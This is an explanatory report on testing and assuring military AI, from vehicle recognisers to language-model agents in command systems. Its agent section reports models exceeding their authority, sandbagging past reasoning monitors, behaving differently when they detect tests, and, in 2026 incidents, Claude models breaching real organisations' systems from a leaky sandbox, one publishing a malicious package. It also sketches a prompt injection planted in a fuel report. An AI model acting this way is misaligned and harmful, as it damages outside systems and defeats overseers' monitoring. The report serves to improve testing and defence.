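Suppose one flight in 1,000 takes place in dense haze, where the recogniser fails half the time, and it almost never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.05 per cent, or one failure in 2,000 ordinary flights. If the testers instead make 100 of 200 flights in dense haze, they should see about 50 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which is the share of flights in dense haze in normal use divided by their share in the test. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002/200, or 0.05 per cent. The testers would need about 200,000 ordinary flights to estimate the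 rate as precisely.

This works only if the testers know how often each condition occurs in operations and have sampled every condition in which failures occur. If the recogniser also fails on lorries photographed from behind at dusk, and the test includes almost no such images, the estimate will probably be too low and the results will not show the error. In war, the enemy partly determines P(x), so the weights can be wrong as soon as the day after the test.

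### Sequential and Bayesian tests

A sequential test lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. One standard design can distinguish a component that fails once in 10,000 trials from one that fails once in 1,000, with about a 5 per cent risk of error either way. Testers reject the component if it fails twice within roughly the first 1,800 trials, and accept it after 3,270 trials without a failure. Stopping early therefore saves most of the trials on a bad component, but a good one still needs almost as many as it would in a test of fixed length.

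The component and the stopping rule must stay fixed during the test. Suppose the developers retrain the recogniser after every failed test and start a new run of 2,995 trials, but every version has a true failure rate of one in 1,000. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten versions passes.

Bayesian testers start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about the failure rate, and update it with each result. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, they need 2,994 failure-free trials, one fewer than without a prior, for 95 per cent probability that the rate is below one in 1,000. Larger reductions have to come from earlier evidence. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes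 work on Bayesian methods that draw on contractors' tests, developmental tests, simulation and operational tests.

Suppose a programme has 20,000 failure-free simulated runs and counts each as 0.1 of a live trial. Together they count as 2,000 live trials, which leaves 994 to fly. If each run counts as 0.05, the programme has to fly 1,994, and if each counts as 0.15, it doesn't have to fly any. The number of live trials required therefore depends mainly on a judgement about the simulator. Strigini makes the same point about cars, where confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

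### What failure rate to demand

Existing weapons are a sensible comparison for missed targets. The Air Force required the Small Diameter Bomb II to work 80 per cent of the time by the end of operational testing, and in fiscal 2018 DOT&E calculated a figure of 79 per cent. If one bomb in five fails for other reasons, there is little point in requiring its recogniser to miss only one armoured vehicle in 10,000. A limit of one in 100 is strict enough, and 299 independent trials without a miss can show that the recogniser meets it.

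Attacking a civilian lorry is a different kind of failure, and the bomb's reliability does not indicate what rate is acceptable. It is more natural to compare the recogniser with the crews who would otherwise make the decision, working at a realistic pace on the same scenes. If crews mislabel 4 per cent of lorries and the recogniser mislabels 2 per cent, a test with about 900 lorries for each has an 80 per cent chance of showing that the recogniser is better. The published figure of 84 per cent for soldiers identifying tanks cannot be the benchmark because it has no accompanying false-alarm rate.

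Matching the crews may not be enough, because a machine can examine far more vehicles than they can. On the road with 10,000 lorries, a recogniser that mislabels one in 1,000 still produces ten false "armoured" labels. Adding a second recogniser with the same error rate would reduce the rate to one in a million only if the two made their mistakes independently. Butler and Finelli found no adequate basis for assuming this of separately written programs, and similar training pictures are an obvious reason for two recognisers to fail together. Testers should therefore test the pair as one system and claim only what the joint trials support.

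Researchers disagree about how far software reliability can be quantified. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that programmes which only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

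A programme could defensibly require the vehicle recogniser to mislabel fewer than one lorry in 1,000 within the declared operating envelope, and to do no worse than trained crews in any major condition. About 3,000 independent recorded scenes could support that claim, with live flights to check that the recordings are realistic. A claim of one in 10,000 before release would need ten times as many scenes, or an assumption that the tests have not checked. Failure rates from the ordinary scenes do not apply when an enemy chooses the disguise, so for that case the programme should report which attacks it tried and how often they worked.

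## Can language models and agents in command systems be tested this way?

Counting trials suits a vehicle recogniser because the tester supplies every picture and the label returned for one has no effect on the next. Armed forces are now putting language models into command systems as agents, which work through a task in many steps and may keep notes between sessions. At each step the model chooses an action, such as searching a database or handing a task to another agent, and uses the result to choose the next. The tester therefore no longer supplies all the inputs, and one trial can affect the next.

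### Agent Network

In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced a set of agents called Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with three regional commands, building on software from Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The trade publication MeriTalk lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among the uses.

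The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. It did not say in the announcement what the tests would be or what result would count as a failure.

The number of agents also makes testing difficult. DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China* reports that the Pentagon has deployed more than 100,000 agents through another platform, GenAI.mil. Testing each for one hour would take 50 testers a year. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official outside the Agent Network programme said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

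### Eight assumptions

Richard and colleagues screened 26 American, British and NATO documents, extracted 240 established testing practices, and worked out what each one assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They arrived at eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

In one of their five scenarios, an agent tracks the status of military units across a theatre of operations and recommends which unit should do each task. It queries reporting systems and logistics feeds on its own initiative and includes new units as they arrive.

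| What testers assume | How the force-allocation agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, and one test can stand for a class | Two transfers of units can have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which feeds to query |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | New units bring new feeds during the campaign |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step depends on the one before |
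| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Component tests are a reliable guide to the whole system | If agents share the work, they exchange free text written during the run |
| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | Recommendations arrive fastest when officers are busiest |

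Richard and colleagues doubt that test results, even sound ones, show how an agent will behave later, such as whether 500 passed trials in March show how it will behave in May. Instead of making one broad claim that an agent is reliable, they derive ten smaller claims and look for methods that could support each.

| Claim | What testers would need to show | A candidate method |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent is fit for one stated role and context | Sample scenarios from a declared set of conditions |
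| Correct path | They can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | Review every step |
| Executable constraints | Software checks critical actions before they take effect | Write the limits as code |
| Discrimination | They can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeat runs with everything else fixed |
| Diagnosis | They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Change the agent's memory and compare |
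| Correction | A correction reaches everything that depended on the error, in time | Trace and repair dependent records |
| Composition | Results for single agents still hold for the team | Rerun scenarios with the team arranged differently |
| Interfaces | They can observe and describe what agents pass to each other | Alter the messages and watch the effect |
| Attribution and propagation | They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Plant known faults |
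| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitor the whole team for gradual change |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record supports no broad claim about how a whole system of agents will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims about a bounded mission, the correctness of each step, coded limits and measured variation, if the methods mature. However, they infer the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, without testing an agent themselves, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Many of the methods in the second table have never been tried in a command system.

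### An envelope for actions

The vehicle recogniser's operating envelope is a set of conditions such as visibility and height. The force-allocation agent also needs limits on what it may do. Richard and colleagues describe two recommendations it might make. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other, an hour before the attack, reassigns the unit screening the main attacking force and leaves that force exposed. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit", test one, and assume the other also works.

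Trying every action is impractical because 40 units and 12 tasks allow 440 single transfers and about 85 million sequences of three transfers.

Coded limits are more practical. A programmer could write a rule that nobody may reassign a screening unit within six hours of an attack without the commander's approval, and ordinary software would check each action against it. Testers can examine this rule like any other code, and it applies however oddly the model behaves. But the check depends on accurate data, so if a database lists the screening unit as a reserve, the software will allow the transfer. The agent might also divert the unit's fuel, which would have much the same effect without breaking the rule. A programmer also can't write "support the commander's intent" as a rule of this kind.

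Developers also train models to stay within their authority. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond its authorised target to complete it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence from any test without failures depends on the number of runs.

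Testers have to check the steps an agent took as well as its recommendation, since an agent can recommend a sensible transfer after opening a file it had no authority to open. Reading thousands of long logs takes too many people, so researchers often use a second language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. They consider such judges suitable for exploration and triage but not for certification.

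### Instructions hidden in a fuel report

An enemy may only have to write a sentence to deceive an agent, whereas deceiving the vehicle recogniser requires changing how a vehicle looks. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it retrieves as text, and may confuse the two. An attacker exploits this with an indirect prompt injection, an instruction placed in material that the agent will later read.

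An enemy who captures a supply unit's terminal could file a routine fuel report that ends with an instruction for any automated reader to list the neighbouring battalion as unavailable. Software that checks only format and range will accept the report, because its format is right and its numbers are plausible. If the agent follows the instruction, it will plan without that battalion.

Models have become much better at resisting such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an average success rate for the defender of 99.79 per cent, up from 96.23 per cent, which means about one attack in 480 still succeeds. But an enemy with access to a reporting system can send many messages. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 330 attempts would give the enemy an even chance of succeeding at least once.

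That calculation is only a rough guide. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing, and an enemy may think of attacks that GPT-Red does not produce. But the enemy would also have to guess how the agent is set up, with little feedback. A test team should therefore write attacks for the particular agent and its real message formats, and report how many attempts it needed. OpenAI already does something similar for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, where a model passes at n attempts only if it withstands all n.

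Attacking agents one at a time is not enough if they will work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time. Together they produced unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. That figure does not apply to command systems, because an enemy could not normally choose how their models are combined, but testers should still attack the assembled system.

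A planted instruction can also keep affecting the agent after the report containing it is deleted, for example if the agent has copied "battalion unavailable" into its memory. Testers need to plant false information, let the agent work through several simulated days, correct the original record, and then check for recommendations that still depend on the error.

### How early differences spread

Small numerical differences like those described earlier can change a word in a language model's answer. In an agent, that word may be the name of the next database to query, and all the later steps depend on what that database contains.

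Suppose the force-allocation agent checks the screening unit's status in a logistics feed in 90 per cent of runs and in the unit's last written report in the other 10 per cent. After reading the feed, it wrongly recommends moving the unit 1 per cent of the time. The written report is a day old, and after reading it the agent makes the mistake 40 per cent of the time. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049, or 4.9 per cent

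If testers simplified the trial by giving the agent the logistics feed every time, they would measure 1 per cent. Replaying recorded answers has a similar weakness, because the agent may ask a question on the second run that has no recorded answer.

Memory also makes the trials depend on each other. Twenty runs that start with an empty memory show how the agent behaves on its first day. By the tenth day it has accumulated notes, some of which may be its own inferences stored alongside real observations. Testers can save the memory at several points in an exercise, run repeated trials from each, and treat the saved memory as another factor to vary, like haze or height for the recogniser.

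Differences between teams of agents can be too small to distinguish from this variation. Richard and colleagues cite work in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the differences between runs. Even when testers establish that an agent's behaviour really changed, they still have to decide whether the change was a fault. If the agent moves air defence to the top of its list, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted. The recommendation looks the same in both cases, and there is no standard criterion for telling them apart.

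### Models that notice the test

A language model can detect signs of a test, such as invented place names or a conveniently placed password, and behave better than it would in service. This problem does not arise with a recogniser that has fixed settings, since it has no way to treat a picture differently because it comes from a test.

Fortune reported in 2025 that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not rule out that recognising the tests was part of the reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived in them. Forkast reported in 2026 that in Apollo's tests GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them without mentioning it.

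Counts of such remarks can also rise for reasons other than greater awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in an automated audit the remarks were about 30 per cent more common with that model than with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, attributes the increase mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. The system card also describes attempts to use the model's internal representations to measure awareness that it does not express.

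OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can establish. It also found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors of its written reasoning noticing. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it tends to, and in OpenAI's tests it broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, a military tester cannot assume that a low score means a weak model.

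### Simulated targets that were real

Several incidents in 2026 involved the opposite mistake. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

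The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then wrote that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the record of its run, it usually continued the attack.

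Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its assessment in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The attack continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reading of evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

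These models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued goals beyond the exercise. An agent that allocates units has no instructions to attack, but it could face the same confusion if a force rehearses on the network it uses in operations, because real and invented messages would arrive through the same channels. If the agent treated a real order as part of an exercise, it might release a unit that was needed.

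Testers can at least verify that a test environment is isolated instead of relying on a line in the instructions. But some tests need a live connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Monitoring matters more in such tests, and its effectiveness depends on what the monitor examines. Anthropic found that its new monitors that review written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated. Its monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

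*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies test models directly for concealment and evasion of oversight, and test whether their controls would contain a model that behaved this way. Testing would begin in controlled developmental trials and move gradually to operational ones, starting with unclassified, low-stakes work. Agencies would set acceptable failure rates beforehand and write them into prototype contracts, so that a supplier whose model failed would not receive a production contract.

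Apollo carries out evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the recommendation. But Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that they know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model will behave as intended, and that nobody can yet set a precise threshold. Their case for testing the controls is the stronger part of the memorandum, because a control can work even when the behavioural tests have missed something.

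### A human reviews the output

The Department of War says that a person reviews every recommendation from Agent Network. This review offers real protection. An agent that can only read and recommend cannot move a unit, so a hidden instruction does harm only if an officer accepts the result. When the agent plans next week's allocation, the staff have time to open its sources and compare its plan with their own.

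The reply is weaker when recommendations come too quickly to check, as Maven's targets can. Officers also don't see the feeds that the agent never queried. Richard and colleagues cite research finding that more automation tends to improve routine performance but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. A high approval rate isn't reassuring by itself, because it could mean either that the agent's recommendations are good or that officers have stopped checking them.

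Testers can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors. Suppose they insert 100 wrong recommendations into an exercise run at a realistic pace, and the officers reject 70. If the agent's own error rate is 2 per cent and the officers catch the same share of those errors, 0.6 per cent of recommendations will be wrong and approved, or three in a day of 500 recommendations. For this estimate to hold, the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. Richard and colleagues left human supervision out of their ten claims because assessing it requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover. Human supervision, the safeguard the department relies on most, therefore needs its own test programme.

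A programme using the methods available in 2026 could make a reasonable case for a force-allocation agent that reads a fixed list of feeds, recommends without acting, passes its output through coded rules and starts each day from a known memory. Its testers could report how often complete runs went wrong, how many attacks it took to mislead the agent, and what share of planted errors the officers caught. Commanders will probably want an agent that remembers last month, connects to new units as they arrive and delegates work to other agents, and these measurements would not apply to that agent even if it used the same model.

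## How do test results support a decision to field, and when do they expire?

A test team for the vehicle recogniser might finish with a limit for haze, a report from its red team, a record of repeat runs and a count of scenes without a failure. The official who decides whether to issue the aircraft must judge what these results show together and how long they will remain valid.

### A small assurance case

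A test team can set out its reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work of building one for a learned component into six stages, which cover the component's role, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The Department of Defense recommends this process for autonomous systems with learned components.

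The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), it should identify, among other things, the model version, the operating conditions, who has authority and how much risk is acceptable. For the recogniser, the team might claim that version 4, running on the aircraft's own computer with its current camera, labels fewer than one civilian lorry in 1,000 as an armoured vehicle. The claim would cover only daylight flights with at least 5 kilometres of visibility, no snow on the ground and a crew member approving each attack.

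| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are in the right place | Error rates on both sides of each limit | A factor nobody listed, such as smoke |
| Errors on lorries are rare inside the limits | 2,995 independent recorded scenes with no lorry mislabelled | The recordings differ from live flight |
| Known tricks rarely work | Six weeks of attacks by specialists; free play by ten opposing teams | The enemy finds a trick that nobody tried |
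| The output barely varies | 100 scenes replayed 20 times each on the aircraft's computer | Later aircraft carry a different chip |
| The aircraft detects when it has left the limits | Detector trials on vehicle types left out of training | An unfamiliar vehicle looks like a familiar one |

The Department of Defense calls the entries in the last column "defeaters" and wants the team to answer each one.

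The argument is the team's explanation of why the evidence is enough, and it depends heavily on judgement. For example, the recorded scenes support the figure of one in 1,000 only if they are a fair substitute for live flights. As with a simulator, a few dozen matching live flights cannot prove that they are. A team that keeps the figure is relying on its knowledge of cameras, and should write that down where a reviewer can challenge it.

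Doubts about the supporting claims also add up. If the team has 95 per cent confidence in each of the five, its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence overall, it would need 99 per cent in each, which raises the number of failure-free scenes required from 2,995 to 4,603. Even this calculation is optimistic, because nobody can put a percentage on the chance that a factor is missing from the list.

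*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. The car exists only in a simulator and its operating conditions are deliberately minimal, yet the case required 34 items of evidence. It omits deliberate attacks, which the car-safety standard it follows excludes, but a weapon's safety case would have to include them. Borg and colleagues also warn that simulated training data are especially weak for negative examples, which are objects other than pedestrians for their detector and civilian lorries for the recogniser.

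### How the results affect each other

An attack can succeed even when every condition is within the declared limits, because the testers set those limits using undisguised vehicles. Attacks may also be easier near a limit. Suppose the gap between the recogniser's "armoured" and "lorry" logits for a vehicle is 4 in clear air and 1.5 in haze, and a camouflage net reduces it by 2. The net changes the label in haze but not in clear air. A red team therefore needs to repeat its attacks at the limits.

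Attackers can deceive the out-of-distribution detector as well. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe attacks that make an unfamiliar object, such as an excavator, look familiar so that the detector raises no alarm, and attacks that make a familiar object look unfamiliar. A tank crew could benefit from the second kind if an alarm makes the aircraft hold fire. They found that some earlier detectors resisted one kind of attack but remained vulnerable to the other. Their method, like randomised smoothing, runs on many noisy copies of a picture. It combines the median score with the spread of the scores, because scores for unfamiliar pictures tend to be less stable. Under attack, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 40 points of AUROC on standard sets of everyday pictures.

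Training the recogniser to resist attacks may leave its detector of unfamiliar inputs vulnerable to them. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a small network sorts points on a plane into two known classes, with two further regions of unfamiliar points. The example suggests that developers also need to include attacks on unfamiliar examples in training.

A defence that uses random noise can reintroduce variation between runs. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.50, and the score for any one picture varies by up to 0.02 either way. A vehicle with an average score of 0.51 will set off the alarm on some runs and not on others. If each alarm makes the aircraft hold fire, the aircraft will also switch in and out of holding fire. Developers can reduce this switching by cancelling an alarm only when the score falls below 0.45, but testers then have to measure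 how long false alarms last.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering whether failures have a common cause. Suppose the recogniser labels 10 per cent of unfamiliar civilian vehicles "armoured", and the detector misses 30 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles. Multiplying the rates suggests that 3 per cent of unfamiliar civilian vehicles will be both mislabelled and missed. But if the detector uses the recogniser's own features, it may miss the same vehicles that the recogniser mislabels, and the true figure could be 10 per cent. The team therefore has to test the two together, as with a pair of recognisers.

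### Who tests, who judges and who accepts the risk

Separate offices can each approve a system and still miss a weakness that none of them checks for. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by staff of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, gives the example of a robot reviewed by two groups. A security team looks for ordinary software flaws and a safety board checks that the machinery is reliable, but neither checks whether an altered picture could make the robot move dangerously. The paper's framework combines all the results into one argument.

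Different people should build, test and approve the component. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want independent testers to check the model before deployment, using data the developers did not have during training. A reviewer then judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and an official with authority over the programme accepts or refuses the remaining risk. Kapusta and colleagues treat review and acceptance as separate steps, but leave each organisation to decide who carries them out and how much risk is acceptable.

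Under their framework, developers keep assessing and improving the system until the case is accepted. Repeating the process is sensible if each round removes a real fault, but a team that tries often enough may also pass by luck, as in the earlier example of retraining after every failed test. The Department of Defense recommends documenting the acceptable risk before deployment. An official who has written down a limit of one lorry in 1,000 would find it harder to accept one in 200 after a disappointing test.

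The official also needs to know what the case assumes about the crew. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that many systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, and that testers generally do not check effectively whether people can do this. The claim for the recogniser covers only flights on which a crew member approves each attack, so the evidence should include exercises that measure how many planted errors real crews catch.

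### Runtime assurance

Conditions can change after take-off, so a programme may add runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor checks the complex component during use and switches to a safe fallback when a limit is crossed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains the method for a proposed test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one.

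The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and the network's proposed command, then calculates whether the aircraft will stay safe if it follows that command. It passes safe commands on unchanged. Otherwise, it can make a small correction, called filtering, or switch to a fallback manoeuvre prepared in advance. In a latched design, the fallback stays in control until the aircraft meets a stated condition. The proposed test also included a human safety pilot who could take over at any time.

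The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose the aircraft is d metres behind the leader, must stay at least 150 metres away, is closing at v metres per second and can slow down by a metres per second every second. It is safe only while

d − 150 − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

With v = 40 and a = 2, the aircraft needs 400 metres to stop closing, so the monitor has to act at 550 metres or earlier. At 300 metres the aircraft is still within the rules, but it can no longer slow down in time to stay within them.

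A few measurable quantities define safety in this example. For the vehicle recogniser, a monitor could check the aircraft's height and position and the detector's alarm, but it could not check whether an object labelled a lorry is one. If a simple, trusted program could do that, the force would not need the recogniser. Runtime assurance can therefore limit where and when a wrong label does harm, but it cannot correct a confident wrong label inside the envelope.

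The fallback must also be safe. A self-driving car can often slow down and pull over. The obvious equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire, which protects the people in the vehicle if it is a lorry, but exposes the force's own troops if it is a tank advancing on them. An interceptor that stops attacking lets the incoming drone through. The aircraft could ask its crew to decide, but the enemy may have jammed the radio, and circling while it waits uses fuel and exposes it to air defences.

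An enemy who learns the rules can also trigger the fallback on purpose. If every alarm makes the aircraft hold fire, a pattern that sets off the alarm protects a tank just as effectively as one that hides it. Commanders therefore need to choose a fallback for each kind of mission before launch. On a patrol over a busy road, it is reasonable to hold fire and report the vehicle. To defend a base, they may need a gunner or a second weapon ready to take over. Testers should try each fallback under realistic conditions, including a jammed radio, and measure how often it starts unnecessarily.

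### Fifty issues in a neural-network-controlled aircraft

Protections of this kind can have gaps that ordinary reviews miss. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes preparations for a July 2023 flight of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, controlled by neural networks trained in simulation. The aircraft's own computer clipped extreme commands and disabled the network if speed or altitude went outside set bounds. Developers had also trained the network to stay within limits and built in a function that let it disable itself if it exceeded them. A remote pilot could switch off the network at any time.

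After the usual airworthiness and safety reviews, a team carried out a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts using this method draw a diagram of every controller, human or machine, with the commands it sends and the information it receives. For each command, they ask what harm could follow if the controller sends it, fails to send it, or sends it at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. They then look for ways each harmful case could arise. The team treated the network as a black box that could do anything at any moment, and asked whether the protections could handle it.

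The team found that the aircraft's computer limited the size of each command but allowed dangerous combinations, and could not detect a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. The settings for the automatic cut-off were hard to change, so the team could not test it without taking the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" when the network was not in control. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, confusion over who was flying could have been catastrophic, and a scripted manoeuvre for handing control safely back to a person created new risks.

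The Department of Defense reports that the analysis uncovered 50 additional safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes to flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that the earlier reviews were incomplete, but it does not show how many accidents the changes prevented or whether another method would have found the same issues. The department also says the quality of the results can vary widely with the expertise of the people involved. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design. By the time of these tests, the team could address some problems only by adding procedures, which tended to be heavy-handed.

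For the recogniser, such an analysis would cover the crew's screen as well as the software. If the screen shows "recogniser on" while the detector is rejecting every picture, the crew may take an empty display to mean that the road is clear.

### When results expire

Test results apply to one version of a component in particular circumstances. They can expire because the component changes or because the circumstances do. (A language-model agent can also change through its memory, without a new version.)

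| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining or compressing the model | Locked pictures, operating limits, attacks, repeat runs and detector trials |
| New camera or camera software | Operating limits, detector trials and physical disguises |
| New computer or chip | Replays of recorded scenes, with other programs running |
| New threshold | Both error rates, recalculated from saved scores, and attacks |
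| New theatre or season | Operating limits and error rates on local pictures; detector trials with local civilian vehicles |
| New enemy disguise, or an aircraft lost over enemy territory | Attacks and free play |
| New crew procedure | Exercises with planted errors |

Retraining requires the most work because it can change the component's behaviour anywhere. Hodge and colleagues explain that a model can have gaps inside its design domain because the training data were too thin or the model failed to learn from them. Adding snowy pictures to the training data may close one gap and open another, so testers should repeat more than the snow tests.

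The Department of Defense suggests isolating safety-critical code from the rest, so that a small change elsewhere needs only a small test. Developers would also have to reserve processor time for the recogniser. Otherwise, an update to the radio software could slow the recogniser down and change which frames it processes.

The assurance case needs an expiry date as well as a list of events that trigger reassessment, because an enemy gives no notice of a new disguise. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. If new disguises appeared at random, once every four months on average, there would be a 47 per cent chance that none had appeared in the three months after a test. A programme would have to estimate the real rate from intelligence about enemy vehicles and set the expiry date accordingly.

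### Comparing a new version with the old one

When developers change a component, testers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a 2024 presentation from the Pentagon's artificial intelligence office (CDAO), recommends linking tests to the software that manages models, so that test plans can run automatically.

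Overall accuracy is a poor guide to what has changed between versions. Suppose the old recogniser labels 970 of 1,000 pictures correctly and the new one 975. The new version might have corrected 20 errors and introduced 15. If 12 of the new errors involve lorries at twilight, the force may have to exclude twilight from the envelope even though overall accuracy has improved. Testers should compare the versions picture by picture and, if the output varies between runs, repeat the runs so that they don't mistake random variation for an effect of the update.

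Developers who keep reusing a test set will gradually fit their models to it. CDAO advises programmes to save data for future tests. A programme that retrains every month and wants 3,000 unseen scenes each time needs 36,000 a year. To make better use of analysts' time, it can run the old and new versions of the model on a large collection of unlabelled scenes and have analysts check only those the two versions label differently. If the versions disagree on 40 of 50,000 scenes, and analysts find the new version wrong on 15 and the old one on 25, the new version makes ten fewer errors. This comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make, so it does not replace testing on labelled scenes.

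### Monitoring when the truth is rarely known

After a component is fielded, the simplest measure of its performance is its error rate, but testers need correct labels to calculate it, and in war they often won't have them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that testers can compare new inputs with old ones without labels, but that this may flag changes that do not affect performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also describes such false alarms as a weakness of existing methods.

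If a detector normally flags 1 per cent of vehicles, it should flag about ten in 1,000. If it flags 25, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause might be a dirty lens, a new kind of civilian van or an enemy disguise. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to look for both sudden and slow changes, and developers to plan the response to each alert in advance. A good disguise may not affect the detector. The recogniser would then report fewer armoured vehicles, as it would if the enemy had withdrawn.

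A few correct labels can help a great deal. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with the model's predictions on many unlabelled cases. In a simple version of this approach,

estimated error rate = predicted rate on all cases + (true rate − predicted rate on the checked cases)

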